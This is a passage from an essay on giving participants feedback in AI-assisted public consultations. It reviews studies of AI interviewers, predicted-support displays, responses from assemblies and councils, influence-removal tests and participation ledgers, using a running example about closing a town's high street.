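Many people who answer a consultation hear nothing more after they submit their responses. *Voice to Vision* (Hughes, Overney et al., 2025) describes residents of American neighbourhoods who feel that they send their feedback "into a void", with no way to tell whether it affected the plan.

### Four kinds of feedback

The town could tell the woman in group C how it recorded her comment, how her view compares with other residents' views, why the council decided as it did, and, later, what the council carried out. Each explanation needs different data and is useful at a different time.

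| Feedback | What the woman would see | What the town must keep | When it must arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record | "You need to arrive by car to reach the pharmacy" | A link from her comment to every label and summary based on it, and a way to contact her | Before the town combines the comments |
| Position | Where her view falls among the 100 residents' views, and what others said | Everyone's votes or predicted views, and permission to show their words | After she has given her own view, and before any final vote |
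| Reasons | Why the council did or did not exempt disabled drivers | A link from each theme to the part of the decision that deals with it, and the councillors' explanation | With the decision, or with a draft she can still contest |
| News | Whether drivers with blue badges can now get through | A link from each promise to a budget, a date and a person who updates it | At each stage of the work, perhaps for years |

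Software can produce the record and the position with almost no help. It can't supply the reasons, because a language model could write equally plausible justifications for closing the street and for leaving it open, and only the councillors know why they voted as they did. News is the simplest to produce, but someone must still have the job of sending it after the consultation team has moved on.

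A participant's position is the hardest thing to show without exposing who they are. Pseudonyms protect people fairly well in a national study, but in a town of 100, everybody will recognise the participant who can't walk from the car park to the pharmacy, even under a pseudonym.

All four depend on links between comments and decisions, which planning departments often lack. Hughes and colleagues spent five months working with 12 planners and 9 residents to design a system for making these links. The planners typically worked in spreadsheets, which made it hard to find connections between different kinds of input. The system gave planners a tool for analysing comments and residents a public website that linked the comments to the resulting plans.

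In an evaluation with 24 people, residents liked seeing themselves and others reflected in the material and how much work went into the decisions. They also kept asking to see concretely how people's comments connected to what the city would do, which the website could show only where a connection existed. Most of the public engagement was over before the project began, and two of the researchers were planners on the team running it. The evaluation is therefore better evidence of what residents want than of whether the system changed a plan.

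### Correcting the record in time

Correcting the woman's record, like correcting an agent's memory, does little unless the town also corrects everything based on it. The town should therefore set aside a week for checking, then run the summary again before publishing it.

In the system they tested, Fulay and colleagues let participants check how their input was used. An AI interviewer talked to people about their lives and opinions, and a language model read each transcript and predicted, from 0 to 100, how strongly the person would support a proposal. Interviewees could see their own predicted position and the excerpts that others would hear, next to a control labelled "Disagree with prediction?".

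The model placed people on the same side of a proposal as their own votes 82 percent of the time. At that accuracy, it would place 18 of the town's 100 residents on the wrong side, which is more people than there are in group C.

People may not use a correction button, as the low use of revision tools on Habermolt suggests, so an organiser shouldn't treat silence as approval. A specific question would probably work better than a general invitation to check. The town could ask the woman, "Would a ramp be enough, or do you need to arrive by car?" Fulay and colleagues' model gave a confidence score with each prediction, so an organiser could start with the people for whom the scores were lowest.

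Corrections can introduce bias. If the traders' association reminds its members to check their records and nobody reminds the disabled residents in group C, the shopkeepers' records will be more accurate. Telephoning a random sample from each group would reveal the difference. The record should also show participants' original words beside the system's interpretation of them. One participant in Fulay and colleagues' study feared that AI might "change my words", and another wanted to be able to check its output against the transcript.

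### An experiment in which everyone lost

Fulay and colleagues used this system to test whether feedback helps people accept a decision they dislike. They recruited 181 people in the United States through Prolific, balanced among liberals, moderates and conservatives. Some first had a 45-minute spoken interview with the AI. About a week later, everyone voted on three proposals: a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour, the use of race and gender in hiring to combat inequality, and a strong preference for domestic over foreign job applicants. They also wrote a reason for each vote.

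Some participants then saw a display that showed each interviewee as a small figure. The figure's horizontal position showed the person's predicted support for the proposal, and its vertical position showed how much relevant experience they had described. Clicking on a figure opened a short biography and recordings from the interview. Before continuing, participants had to open the profiles of three people, one each with low, medium and high predicted support.

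This gave four groups: 42 people had both the interview and the display, 48 had only the interview, 44 had only the display, and 47 had neither. At the end, every participant saw a decision on each proposal that went against their own vote.

The table compares the first three groups with the people who had neither, in standard deviations. The figures for "both" are the sum of the two separate effects and their interaction.

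| Outcome | Interview only | Display only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the decisions | 0.19 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| Trust in the process | 0.19 | 0.71 | 0.37 |
| Feeling heard | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| Willingness to abide by the decisions | 0.11 | 0.34 | 0.22 |

The interview on its own made people feel more heard but had no clear effect on trust. The display on its own clearly raised understanding and trust. Its effects on feeling heard and on willingness to abide by the decisions are less certain (p = .06 for each). The display did not change people's opinions of the proposals, so the gain in trust did not come from persuading them that the decision was right.

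The measure of feeling heard combines three questions, but the answers to them were not very consistent with each other (Cronbach's alpha was 0.55, and researchers usually want at least 0.7), so the separate answers are more informative. The interview raised agreement with "I felt heard during this process" by about two points, while the display barely changed it. The display raised agreement with "I felt that my input was valuable" by about one point, and the interview's effect on that question was smaller and uncertain. Talking to an attentive interviewer seems to make people feel listened to, while seeing the crowd on the display seems to make them think their contribution mattered.

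The headline figure for trust, 0.71, applies only to people who had not given an interview. Among those who had, the display raised trust by 0.18 (0.37 minus 0.19), which is too small to distinguish reliably from zero in a study of this size. This matters for organisers who plan to interview people and then show them the results. The larger figure may be a better guide for consultations where people only vote and write a line or two.

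Fulay and colleagues suggest that people who had given an interview felt more invested and so reacted worse to losing. That is plausible, and it would be awkward for organisers, because the people who put the most effort into a consultation would be the hardest to reconcile to its outcome. But the interviewees may also have differed from the other participants from the start. The researchers invited interviewees back for the second stage and recruited new people for the groups without an interview. Someone who returns after a long interview may be more committed than someone who signs up for a single session.

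The comparison was also weak, because people who did not see the display learned little beyond the outcome and that a majority had supported it. A simple table of votes might have produced much of the same gain. The experiment also could not separate the effect of the recordings from that of the biographies or the map.

### A crowd chosen to match the decision

The researchers simulated the decisions and selected each crowd, from the same set of interviews, to agree with the outcome. Participants who voted for the $30 minimum wage saw the proposal fail, alongside a crowd whose predicted support averaged 41 percent. Those who voted against it saw it pass, alongside a crowd whose predicted support averaged 63 percent.

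The researchers did this by changing each interviewee's chance of appearing. They looked for the chances closest to equal that would bring the crowd's average support to a target, which was 25 when the proposal was to fail and 75 when it was to pass. In symbols, they chose weights wᵢ to minimise

Σ(wᵢ − 1/n)², with Σwᵢ = 1 and Σwᵢsᵢ = target,

where sᵢ is person i's predicted support, n is the number of people and no weight is negative. Suppose five people have predicted support of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, an average of 50. To lower the average to 40, the method gives them chances of 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10 percent instead of 20 percent each. In the experiment, too few people held strong views on the less popular side to reach the targets, but every crowd ended up on the side of the decision.

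The display as a whole was misleading, even though each profile showed a real person speaking in their own voice. One participant who saw their own profile reasonably suspected that the percentages "were not real", but was reassured by hearing their own recording. Another said, "I could see how people voted", when the display showed a model's predictions for people the researchers had selected.

Fulay and colleagues had good reasons for this design. They wanted to study people who lose, because people examine a procedure most closely when they lose. If they had used real majorities, only people with unpopular views would have lost, and those people may differ from everyone else in how readily they trust a process. If the crowd had visibly disagreed with the decision, the study would have tested how people react to a contradiction. The researchers also selected profiles instead of altering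 the scores, so each person's position still matched what they said. No real policy depended on the result.

The design is therefore suited to testing how losers react to seeing other people's reasons, but it can't show that their trust was deserved. Trust rose in response to a crowd the researchers had arranged, so a display can raise trust without being accurate. An accurate display might raise it as much or more, but the experiment had no group that saw one. A council that had already decided to close the high street could use the same method to show every shopkeeper a crowd of residents who want it closed.

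An organiser can guard against this by publishing every position, so that anyone can recompute the average, and the rule for choosing which profiles to feature. The featured profiles need separate treatment because they give a small group more attention than its size would. For the minimum wage, 5 people with low predicted support and 23 with high predicted support had described experiences relevant enough to feature. The system picked one person at random from each group. This is a good way to make sure people hear from a minority, provided that the size of each group appears beside the profiles.

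### What the losers asked for

The researchers also held 22 follow-up interviews. People who had not seen the display wanted basic information, such as vote counts and the arguments on the other side. One wanted to know "who said yes, who said no", and another called the process "rigged".

A vote count did not satisfy everyone. One participant who had seen the display objected that majority support is "not a reason", since it leaves out whether a policy would be good for business. Another asked for "a sentence or two about why it didn't pass". Both wanted reasons, which a better display of participants' opinions would not provide. The woman in group C could see from a perfectly accurate display that 60 residents want the street closed and still not know whether any councillor had thought about the pharmacy.

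Interviewees also wanted proof that someone had looked at their profile. They had reason to doubt it, because viewers opened only about four profiles on average. One suggested guaranteeing that a minimum number of voters would see each profile. Fulay and colleagues considered showing people how often others had viewed them, but worried that this would encourage them to perform for an audience, as people do on social media. A private receipt after the consultation closes would avoid most of that risk. It could tell the woman that eleven residents and two councillors had played her recording. The number of councillors matters more, because they make the decision.

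Other participants asked to vote again or amend the proposals. One judged the process entirely by its results and assumed that "they must have listened" whenever a decision went the way they wanted. Feedback can't do much for someone who reasons like that unless they agree with the decision.

### Vague summaries and opaque scores

*Agora* (Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026), an experiment with a teaching tool, gives more evidence on the difference between showing people numbers and showing them reasons. (The tool is separate from the Polis-like platform of the same name.) In the experiment, 44 university students wrote policies on the minimum wage and on hiring, aiming to win the support of as many people as possible. The tool drew on AI interviews with 90 people. Each time a student revised a draft, a language model predicted how much each interviewee would support it.

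In the experiment, half of the students used a display like the one in the previous study. They could click on an interviewee, read a summary and hear a 60- to 90-second recording explaining the person's view. The others saw only how predicted support was distributed and how it changed with each draft.

Students who could hear the reasons rated their understanding of other people at 5.60 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.72 for those who saw only the numbers. On average, 59 percent of their drafts acknowledged a competing concern, compared with 31 percent in the other group. The first group's drafts were not reliably more specific or better argued.

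Both groups ended with predicted support of about 70 to 75 percent, but some students who had only the numbers reached that level by obscuring what they meant. One described adding words to "mask the meaning of the statement". A council that judges a draft by its support score could therefore favor one that hides its meaning.

The summaries and scores frustrated students who wanted to meet people's needs. Some found the AI summaries helped them get through many opinions quickly but were too broad or vague to show what needed changing. One student added a subsidy for small businesses to answer an objection, and the model "acted like it never existed". The student couldn't tell whether the interviewees would really have been unmoved or the model had missed the change.

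A better tool would show which sentence changed each prediction and quote the part of the interview behind it. The model already wrote a reason for every prediction, but the tool did not show it to students. The stated reason might not be the true cause of the score, because the reasons a language model gives don't always match how it reached its answer.

The students were the audience, and nobody asked the interviewees whether the tool had represented them well. The woman in the town would be one of the people on the screen, like the interviewees. Ravi and colleagues recommend asking interviewees for their views in future and giving them more control over what they disclose. The findings on learning also need to be replicated, because the study included only 44 students.

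### A duty to reply

An organiser can promise feedback, or a law can require it. The most demanding form is a point-by-point response, which says whether the government accepts each of an assembly's recommendations, and why. The parliament of Ostbelgien, the German-speaking part of Belgium, must give reasons when it rejects a recommendation from the region's permanent citizens' assembly. A reply in the town might read, "Recommendation 4, access for blue badge holders: accepted before noon only, because the street is most crowded in the afternoon." Unlike a general statement such as "We have taken all views into account", this gives the woman a specific reason to respond to. She could point out that the pharmacist prepares her prescription in the afternoon.

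Software can check that every recommendation has a reply, a responsible official and a date, but not that the stated reason is the real one. In a large consultation, officials could write one reply for each theme and have the system send it to everyone whose comment came under that theme. The quality of the replies would then depend on how accurate the records were. If the system had misfiled the woman's comment under kerbs, for example, she would receive a reply that didn't address it.

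Early research on citizens' assemblies largely overlooked whether reasons help people accept a rejection. In *Scaling Up?*, Germann, Marien and Muradova (2022) point out that studies of whether assemblies make decisions seem more legitimate had not considered the damage that might follow when a government ignores the recommendations. Their survey experiment in Ireland varied whether the government honoured the recommendations.

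Goovaerts, De Fine Licht and Marien, in *Decision Acceptance in Times of Participatory Political Decision-Making*, cite later studies in which ignoring recommendations did harm legitimacy. They argue that politicians can limit the harm by explaining themselves publicly. Earlier research they cite offers some support, finding that reasons can make a decision more acceptable even to people who lose. They designed two experiments in Belgium, on climate and safety policy, to test the argument.

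This evidence concerns the general public's reaction to news about an assembly. Members who spent months on the recommendations might be harder to satisfy, as the people whom Fulay and colleagues' AI interviewed seem to have been. Goovaerts and colleagues also describe giving reasons as a way for politicians to signal that they considered the advice, but a skilled press office can send that signal even if no one considered it. Reboot Democracy calls this risk "performative listening" and warns that it produces cynicism instead of trust. The best protection is to require the council's reply while the decision is still a draft, when a bad reason can still have consequences for the council.

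### Whether people take part again

Whether people come back is a more practical test of trust than a survey. *The effect of bureaucratic responsiveness on citizen participation* used 399,364 records from FixMyStreet, a British website where people report problems such as potholes. People whose first report was successful were 57 percent more likely to submit a second. For example, if 20 in 100 people would otherwise have reported again, about 31 would do so after a successful first report.

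The finding is about success, so it is more relevant to getting a pothole filled than to getting a polite answer. It also doesn't prove that success brought people back. Dipoppa and Grossman, who also studied reports of street problems in England, warn that government responsiveness is likely to depend on other factors. A council may respond faster where residents already complain often and persistently, and those residents would have reported again anyway. To address this problem, Dipoppa and Grossman used the timing of local elections, since councils dealt with requests faster in the months before a vote.

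Later news can also mislead by leaving things out. In participatory budgeting, residents choose projects for part of a city's budget. In a chapter of *The Impacts of Democratic Innovations* (Jacquet, Ryan and van der Does, 2023), Paolo Spada found that Brazilian cities rarely gave a full account of what had happened to approved projects beyond the first few years. The cities publicised their early successes, which could hide the many other chosen projects that remained unbuilt.

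In 468 cities, adopting the process initially raised the chance that the mayor's party would win the next election by about 10 percentage points. The effect faded or reversed when cities kept the process longer. Spada's explanation is that a few quick projects make the government look very responsive, but unmet requests then pile up. The data can't confirm this explanation, but it fits the FixMyStreet result, since in both cases people seem to respond to what the government does.

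Spada notes that nobody audits these processes, and argues that they will remain consultative, whatever the law says, until an auditor can take the organisers to court. Even without such an auditor, a council could publish every promise it made, including the late and abandoned ones, and send the list to everyone who took part. If contractors were about to install fixed bollards where the council had promised access for blue badge holders, a participant who had seen the list could object before the work began.

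## Feeling heard compared with having influence

A good reply from the council could make the woman in group C feel heard whether or not the council changed the plan for the high street. Psychologists began to separate feeling heard from having influence in the 1970s, in research on how people settle legal disputes. MacCoun (2005) explains in *Voice, Control, and Belonging* that John Thibaut and Laurens Walker distinguished process control, the ability to influence how evidence and arguments are presented, from decision control, the ability to shape the outcome directly. A consultation gives residents some process control and leaves decision control with the council.

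### When voice helps and when it backfires

In *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990), Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley tested whether giving an opinion still matters when it is too late to affect the decision. They gave 179 students a task with a goal to reach. Some students could give their opinion before the experimenters set the goal, some only afterwards, and some not at all. Those who spoke beforehand gave the highest fairness ratings, but those who spoke afterwards still gave higher ratings than those who never spoke. Students' sense of control explained only part of the benefit of speaking.

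People will also go to some trouble to be heard. In the 1980s, New Jersey tried to reduce its courts' workload by sending car accident claims worth up to $15,000 to compulsory but non-binding arbitration. Cases took longer, because many people who would have settled privately went to a hearing instead. MacCoun reports that private settlements fell from 92 to 45 percent of cases. Litigants rated telling their side of the story as more important than winning or keeping costs down. But a hearing also gave them a ruling on the merits, so they were choosing more than a chance to be heard.

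Robert Folger and colleagues described the opposite reaction, the frustration effect, in 1979. They found that having a say could make people resent an unfair share more once they learned that a peer also thought it unfair. *Can the use of minipublics backfire?* (Van Dijk and Lefevere, 2022) describes a later experiment by Hibbing and Theiss-Morse that shows the effect. One player divided $20 and always kept $17, leaving the participant $3. Participants believed this player had been chosen at random, but he was working with the researchers. Those who could speak to him before he decided rated him as less fair and were less satisfied than those who could not.

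The benefit of voice is much better established than the backlash. MacCoun reviewed hundreds of studies in courts, workplaces and policing, and found that people care about fair procedures even when they lose. The money game and the students' task may have had opposite results because the player who ignored the participants kept the money, whereas the experimenters gained nothing obvious from the goal they set. A council that overrides residents to close a street for cleaner air may therefore face less backlash than one whose members own cafés there.

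Whether a fair hearing helps also depends on what the person loses. In *When do fair procedures not matter?*, Mayer, Greenbaum and colleagues (2009) found in two studies, of 108 and 277 people, that having a voice did not improve people's judgments of fairness when the outcome violated a central part of their identity. A motorist who loses a short cut might be content with a fair hearing. For the woman, a full closure could mean that the town does not regard disabled people as full residents, and a fair hearing might not make that any easier to accept.

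What people are asked to judge also matters. Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996) cite research in which outcomes mattered more than procedures for people's satisfaction with a decision's results, but procedures mattered more for their opinion of the institution that made it. Someone in group C could say without contradiction that the closure is terrible and the council is decent.

### Ignoring a citizens' assembly

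Most people never take part in citizens' assemblies and only hear about them in the news. Two survey experiments tested how these people react when a government ignores an assembly's advice, and found different results.

Van Dijk and Lefevere surveyed 3,102 people in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium, in 2020. Respondents ranked eight transport measures and then read invented newspaper articles. In three versions, an assembly of 50 randomly selected citizens discussed how to spend €10 million and recommended two measures. The government then adopted both, one or neither, depending on the version. In the other versions, the government decided without an assembly.

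The Irish experiment by Germann and colleagues had 1,309 respondents and was about a universal basic income of €200 a week. Everyone read that the final decision had gone against their preference. Some read that the authorities had followed an assembly's recommendation in making that decision. Others read that the assembly had agreed with the respondent but the authorities had overruled it.

The table compares each result with a decision made without an assembly.

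| Measure | Belgium (scale 1 to 7) | Ireland (scale 0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness, advice followed | +0.64 | +0.96 |
| Fairness, advice ignored | −0.64 | +0.45 |
| Acceptance, advice followed | +0.45 | +0.58 |
| Acceptance, advice ignored | −0.53 | +0.14 (not significant) |

In Belgium, holding an assembly and ignoring it was worse than not holding one. In Ireland, it made the process seem slightly fairer. The Irish figures combine decisions by parliament with decisions by referendum. When parliament overruled the assembly, which is closer to the Belgian case, perceived fairness rose by 0.31. That gain could have been due to chance, but it is still very different from the Belgian loss of 0.64.

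The comparison groups may explain some of the difference. The Irish researchers told everyone in advance that the question could go to a citizens' assembly, so respondents in the group without one knew that the authorities had chosen not to hold it. The Belgian articles about ordinary decisions never mentioned the possibility. An ignored assembly may look better when compared with a decision not to hold one. Irish voters have also seen governments adopt some assembly proposals and drop others, so they may expect less. Neither study tested these explanations.

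Partial adoption is more relevant to most organisers. In Belgium, when the government adopted one of the two recommendations, ratings were 0.15 to 0.32 points lower than without an assembly, depending on the measure. Van Dijk and Lefevere treat this result as exploratory. They also cite an OECD count of 55 assemblies and similar bodies, in which about four in ten had all their recommendations implemented, five in ten had some and one in ten had none. In a study of 39 participation processes in Spain, one in ten had all their recommendations implemented, eight in ten had some and one in ten had none.

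These figures give a rough estimate of assemblies' average effect on perceived fairness. The Belgian effects come to between +0.03 and +0.12 points with the OECD's proportions, and between −0.12 and −0.26 with the Spanish proportions. The calculation treats implementation as adoption and assumes that a made-up article has the same effect as real news, so the exact figures mean little. Still, an organiser who expects an assembly to raise trust should first ask how often the government follows assemblies' recommendations.

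The Belgian respondents were volunteers from a panel that overrepresented older people, men and the highly educated. They also learned what the government did but not why, so the experiment did not test how much a good explanation would have helped.

### What the 79 percent measures

Organisers of AI-assisted processes often ask participants whether they think their input will count. Konya, Schirch and colleagues asked this in *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023), which tested a way for the public to write guidelines for AI assistants. They ran the process three times in the United States, on medical advice, vaccines and wars. Each run had three online discussions on Remesh. In the first, 250 to 300 people gave their views, and GPT-4 turned widely supported answers into draft clauses, which experts revised. In the second, a new group of the same size commented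 on the draft. In the third, about 1,000 people voted on the finished text. Each run took two weeks and cost around $10,000.

Across the discussions, 87 percent of participants found the experience enjoyable or meaningful, 75 percent trusted the process and 79 percent believed their input would be used appropriately. For the last figure, participants were asked whether their contributions "will find their way to the appropriate place in the final output". Just before asking, the researchers explained how the process worked and told participants who had commented on a draft that their feedback would be used to refine it. The 79 percent therefore measures what participants expected, and it would have been the same if the researchers had later deleted every comment.

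Belief in appropriate use was highest in the third discussion, where participants had the least left to influence. It was 82 percent, compared with 78 percent in the first discussion and 77 percent in the second, even though people in the third could only vote on the guidelines and could no longer change the wording. They may have been expressing a reasonable belief that the researchers would count their votes properly. They may also simply have liked the guidelines.

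The sample was probably more trusting than the public. Participants were paid, and 31 percent were more excited than concerned about AI, compared with 10 percent in a national poll. Having a say may also raise expectations, since Hildreth, Moore and Blader link voice to overconfidence. By contrast, participants in the Habermas Machine experiments, who mostly felt that they had affected the outcome, were judging something that had already happened.

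Konya and colleagues kept some evidence of where the text came from. After GPT-4 had written the draft clauses, their system identified the participant's answer that best supported each one. This link shows that the answer matches the clause, but doesn't establish that the answer led to it. The facilitators then chose 7 to 15 clauses from the 30 or 40 that GPT-4 typically produced. The clearest case of influence they describe involves experts. Doctors pointed out that the draft mentioned "trusted sources" without defining them and suggested a ranking, which the facilitators added as a new clause.

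### Measuring whether people feel heard

To measure whether participants feel heard, a tested questionnaire such as the one by Roos and colleagues is better than a question the organiser made up, though the organiser should check that answers to its questions are still consistent with each other when the listener is a council. These questions should be about what has happened ("The council understood my point"), and separate questions should cover what participants expect to happen.

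The town could ask residents after they comment, again after they see the summary, and again after the council decides. If the woman's rating fell after she saw the summary, the summary probably misrepresented her. If it fell only after the decision, the cause could be the decision or the explanation for it.

An overall average can hide the people the question is meant to find. Suppose a town's average ratings on a seven-point scale are 6.0 in group A, 5.5 in group B and 2.0 in group C. If group C is small, the town's overall average could still be 5.3, which looks like a success.

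Organisers should therefore report results separately for winners, losers and minorities, because a minority does not always lose. Shopkeepers and disabled residents are both minorities, but if the council exempts deliveries and not disabled drivers, only the disabled residents lose. Organisers should record what people want before the decision, as both survey experiments did, because people may misremember it once they have seen the outcome. They should also telephone some of the people who don't return the questionnaire, since those who felt ignored have little reason to fill in another form.

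Mayer and colleagues found that group C may rate even a well-run hearing poorly if the decision offends its members' sense of who they are. Low ratings are therefore a reason to look for a fault in the process, but they do not prove there was one.

### Removing a group's input

A questionnaire can't measure influence, because participants don't know what would have happened without them. The organiser can measure a group's influence on the part of the process that runs on software by removing the group's input, rerunning the system and comparing the results.

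Suppose the town asks residents how to divide the budget for the high street. The system combines their answers into 40 percent for planting, 30 for loading bays, 20 for disabled access and 10 for signs. Without group C's answers, the result is 45/30/15/10. The total variation distance between the two budgets is:

½ × (|40 − 45| + |30 − 30| + |20 − 15| + |10 − 10|) = 5 percentage points

Group C's input appears to have moved 5% of the budget from planting to access. The organiser should check the direction of the shift as well as its size, because a system that misread the group's comments could move the same amount the wrong way.

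Some of the difference may be chance, because a language model can give different results from the same input. Suppose two runs with everybody included typically differ by 2 points. A group with no influence would then also typically score about 2, because a distance can't be negative. A score of 5 is well above that, but one pair of runs is weak evidence. If the organiser runs each version ten times and compares the two average budgets, the typical chance difference falls to about 0.6 points (2/√10). The model, the instructions and everything else must stay the same across runs.

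Removing any fifteen people might change the budget, so the organiser should also remove fifteen residents at random, several times. If this typically moves the budget by 1 point, group C has more influence than its size alone would give it. If it typically moves the budget by 5 points, the group has about as much influence as any other fifteen people.

The same test works for other kinds of output. For a group statement, the organiser could count how many runs produce a statement that mentions an exemption for disabled drivers, perhaps nine in ten with group C and two in ten without it. In the earlier Polis example with three clusters, the compromise that exempts disabled drivers scores 0.287, and the one that exempts only deliveries scores 0.086. Without group C's votes, and with the other two clusters unchanged, the scores are 0.32 and 0.73, so the deliveries-only compromise ranks first.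 Bakker and colleagues ran a similar test in which they secretly left out some people's opinions, but they measured how much those people agreed with the resulting statement, not how much its content changed.

Removing a group can underestimate its influence when another group makes the same point. Suppose access gets an extra 5 percent of the budget if either the shopkeepers or the disabled residents ask for it. Removing either group changes nothing, because the other still asks, so each appears to have no influence. Removing both takes away the 5 percent. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, deals with this by averaging what each group adds over every order in which the groups could join. Whichever of the two joins first adds 5 percent and the other adds nothing, so each averages 2.5 percent. With three groups, the organiser has to run the system on all seven possible combinations,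 and each further group roughly doubles that number.

The test also misses participants' influence on one another. If the woman's comment persuaded ten neighbours to support the exemption before they voted, their votes stay in the data when the organiser deletes her comment.

### From the output to the decision

The organiser can rerun the software but can't rerun the council's decision. Councillors read the output alongside legal advice, letters from constituents and their own party's promises. They may have settled on 45/30/15/10 before the consultation opened, in which case group C's 5 points in the output had no effect on the street.

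Influence on a decision can also be hard to see. Van Dijk and Lefevere note that it ranges from the adoption of specific recommendations to a diffuse effect on how politicians think about an issue. A councillor who rejects the exemption this year but remembers the pharmacy when the council discusses bus routes has been influenced, but comparing budgets would not show it.

Asking each councillor to write down a preferred budget before and after reading the report would partly address this problem. A change between the two would be better evidence that the report had influence than a match between the report and the decision. It wouldn't be proof, because councillors might guess what the report will say, exaggerate how open-minded they are, or change their minds for some other reason. A government that makes hundreds of similar decisions could get better evidence by choosing at random which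 officials receive a report before they make a first recommendation, but the town has only one high street and so only one such decision to study.

### Voice without power

Critics of consultation have long argued that making people feel heard can disguise the fact that they have no power. The classic statement is *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969) by Sherry Arnstein, who had advised the US housing department on citizen participation. She called participation that does not redistribute power "an empty and frustrating process for the powerless", and she described a ladder with eight rungs. She did not count the bottom two (manipulation and therapy) as participation. She called the next three (informing, consultation and placation) degrees of tokenism. Only the top three (partnership, delegated power and citizen control) give citizens real power.

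On this ladder, the town's consultation is tokenism, however well the software summarises the responses. The therapy rung is an even more uncomfortable comparison for designers of AI interviewers. Arnstein meant programmes that tried to cure poor people's attitudes without changing their circumstances. An organiser does much the same by adjusting a chatbot until residents report feeling heard, without giving the council any reason to change the plan.

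*Reconfiguring Participatory Design to Resist AI Realism* (Gautam, 2024) makes a similar criticism of projects that invite people to help design AI systems. Gautam cites a review of 80 such projects, of which only three involved affected people from start to finish and only ten involved them in deciding the system's scope and purpose. In most projects, participants could therefore comment on how to build a system but not on whether to build it. Gautam argues that this kind of participation co-opts people's labour to win their acquiescence. The figures come from AI design, not public consultation, and don't show what anyone intended. But the town's residents are in a similar position if the council asks them how to close the street without also asking whether to close it.

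The psychological evidence gives critics good reason to worry. MacCoun warns that people's liking for voice and respect leaves them open to manipulation and exploitation. In Fulay and colleagues' experiment, trust rose among people who had no chance of changing the decisions. Lind and colleagues found that letting people speak after a decision has been made can make it seem fairer, so an authority can gain some goodwill without changing its plans.

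Defenders of voice can cite the same experiment, because the students who spoke after the decision valued something other than control, and it would be odd to call them mistaken. The New Jersey litigants gave up quick settlements to get a hearing. Someone whom officials usually overlook may value having a councillor understand why she can't walk from the car park, even if the vote goes against her. But the council deceives her if it lets her think the vote is still open when it has already been decided.

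Defenders also point out that equal influence doesn't mean getting one's way. In a fair vote, each of the town's 100 residents has the same influence, and the 15 in group C can still lose. Germann and colleagues observe that even a small community can't always be unanimous, so many people will always live under rules they oppose. Their experiment also suggests that people can accept this. Respondents rated the process 1.49 points fairer when a referendum made the decision than when parliament did, even though they had all read that their own side lost. An assembly whose advice was followed produced a smaller gain of 0.96 points. People seem to value a share in the decision more than having a few fellow citizens advise on it, which is closer to Arnstein's view than to her opponents'.

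This patience with losing may not extend to everyone. Pilet et al. (2023) found that citizens' assemblies may help re-engage people who have withdrawn from politics, but only if those people expect an outcome they like. Being heard may therefore be least likely to satisfy, on its own, the people with the most reason to doubt that anyone listens.

The removal test can settle part of this dispute. Suppose removing group A's 60 residents moves the budget by 20 points and removing group C's 15 moves it by 5. Both groups moved the budget by a third of a point per person, so group C had its share of influence over the output even if it dislikes the result. But if removing group C changes the budget no more than chance would, and its members still report feeling heard and expect to make a difference, the critics' charge is correct for that consultation.

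Arnstein's supporters could rightly object that equal influence over advice is worth little if the council keeps the decision, and testing the software can't resolve this objection. But moving up Arnstein's ladder does not necessarily help a minority. Under full citizen control, 60 residents could close the street completely. A share of the power protects group C only if it comes with something the majority can't override, such as a legal right to access or a veto over some questions.

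### A ledger of who changed what

Mushkani (2026), in *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation*, proposes a participation ledger to record influence and attach some power to it. The ledger is a machine-readable record for AI systems that public bodies use, such as tools that generate images of a redesigned street. It links each contribution to the changes that the system's maintainers say they made in response, and each change to a test that anyone with access to the system can repeat.

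Suppose residents complain that the tool's images leave out continuous paths for wheelchairs. The ledger stores the complaint, what the residents consented to and whether they were paid. The complaint then becomes a test with a set of prompts and a scoring guide. The maintainers record what they changed and run the test on the old version, the new one and every later update. If an update fails, a community representative can issue a "capability voucher", a formal request to pause that function until the maintainers fix it. Contributors can also earn credits when their tests reveal a new fault, and an organisation may choose to exchange those credits for money.

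The repeatable tests are the best part of the proposal. Most feedback is used once, if at all, and a supplier's next update can undo any improvement it led to without anybody noticing. The vouchers come closest to what Arnstein wanted, because they let people outside the organisation stop something. But they only work if the organisation has agreed to honour them, for example in its contract with a supplier.

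Existing projects publish much poorer records. Mushkani examined the published documents of four urban AI projects, including one with more than 42,000 annotations. Three partially documented the links between contributions and changes, and one did not document them at all. Only one stated how it paid participants. The projects may have kept better records privately, but an outsider could not have checked whether anyone's contribution made a difference.

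The ledger has not been used in a working public system. Mushkani checked that sample entries fit the format, which shows that organisations could keep such records but leaves untested whether they would do so honestly. Mushkani also warns of surveillance, of people submitting poor contributions to collect credits, and of organisations that fill in every field without giving up any power.

Most importantly, the ledger records what maintainers claim, and they can easily credit residents with a change they had already planned. The removal test would help check such claims wherever software produced the change. For decisions that people make, the dates may be more useful, and Mushkani proposes a log that nobody can rewrite without leaving a trace. If the council thanked the woman for the exemption, but the log showed it in a draft from before her comment, she would know that the idea had not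 come from her.

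## What governments and AI companies did with the input

Few real consultations have anything like the ledger Mushkani proposes, so outsiders usually have to judge whether participants had any influence by comparing dates, official replies and what the decision-maker did next.

### Ride-hailing in Taiwan

Advocates of these systems often cite vTaiwan's 2015 consultation on how the government should regulate Uber's drivers, who were carrying passengers without taxi licences. Anyone could vote on statements on Polis, so the participants chose themselves, and they were a tiny fraction of Taiwan's 23 million people. The ministries kept the power to decide, but the organisers had arranged beforehand that widely supported statements would set the agenda for a public meeting with officials, Uber and the taxi trade. Participants could therefore expect officials to discuss their views, though nobody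 had promised them a result.

Audrey Tang, who worked on the process and later became Taiwan's first digital minister, recalls in *AI to Amplify Civic Participation* (2026) that the shared proposals went into discussions with the interested parties and then into "the slower work of regulation". In 2016 the transport ministry created a new type of taxi that passengers could book through an app, with professional drivers and insurance. This fits the statement about liability insurance that had wide support on Polis. But the taxi trade also wanted Uber to meet such requirements, and the ministry might have imposed them without consulting anyone else. The new rules did not settle the dispute. Uber suspended its service in February 2017, after legislators raised the fines for operating illegally, and returned two months later through licensed car-rental companies.

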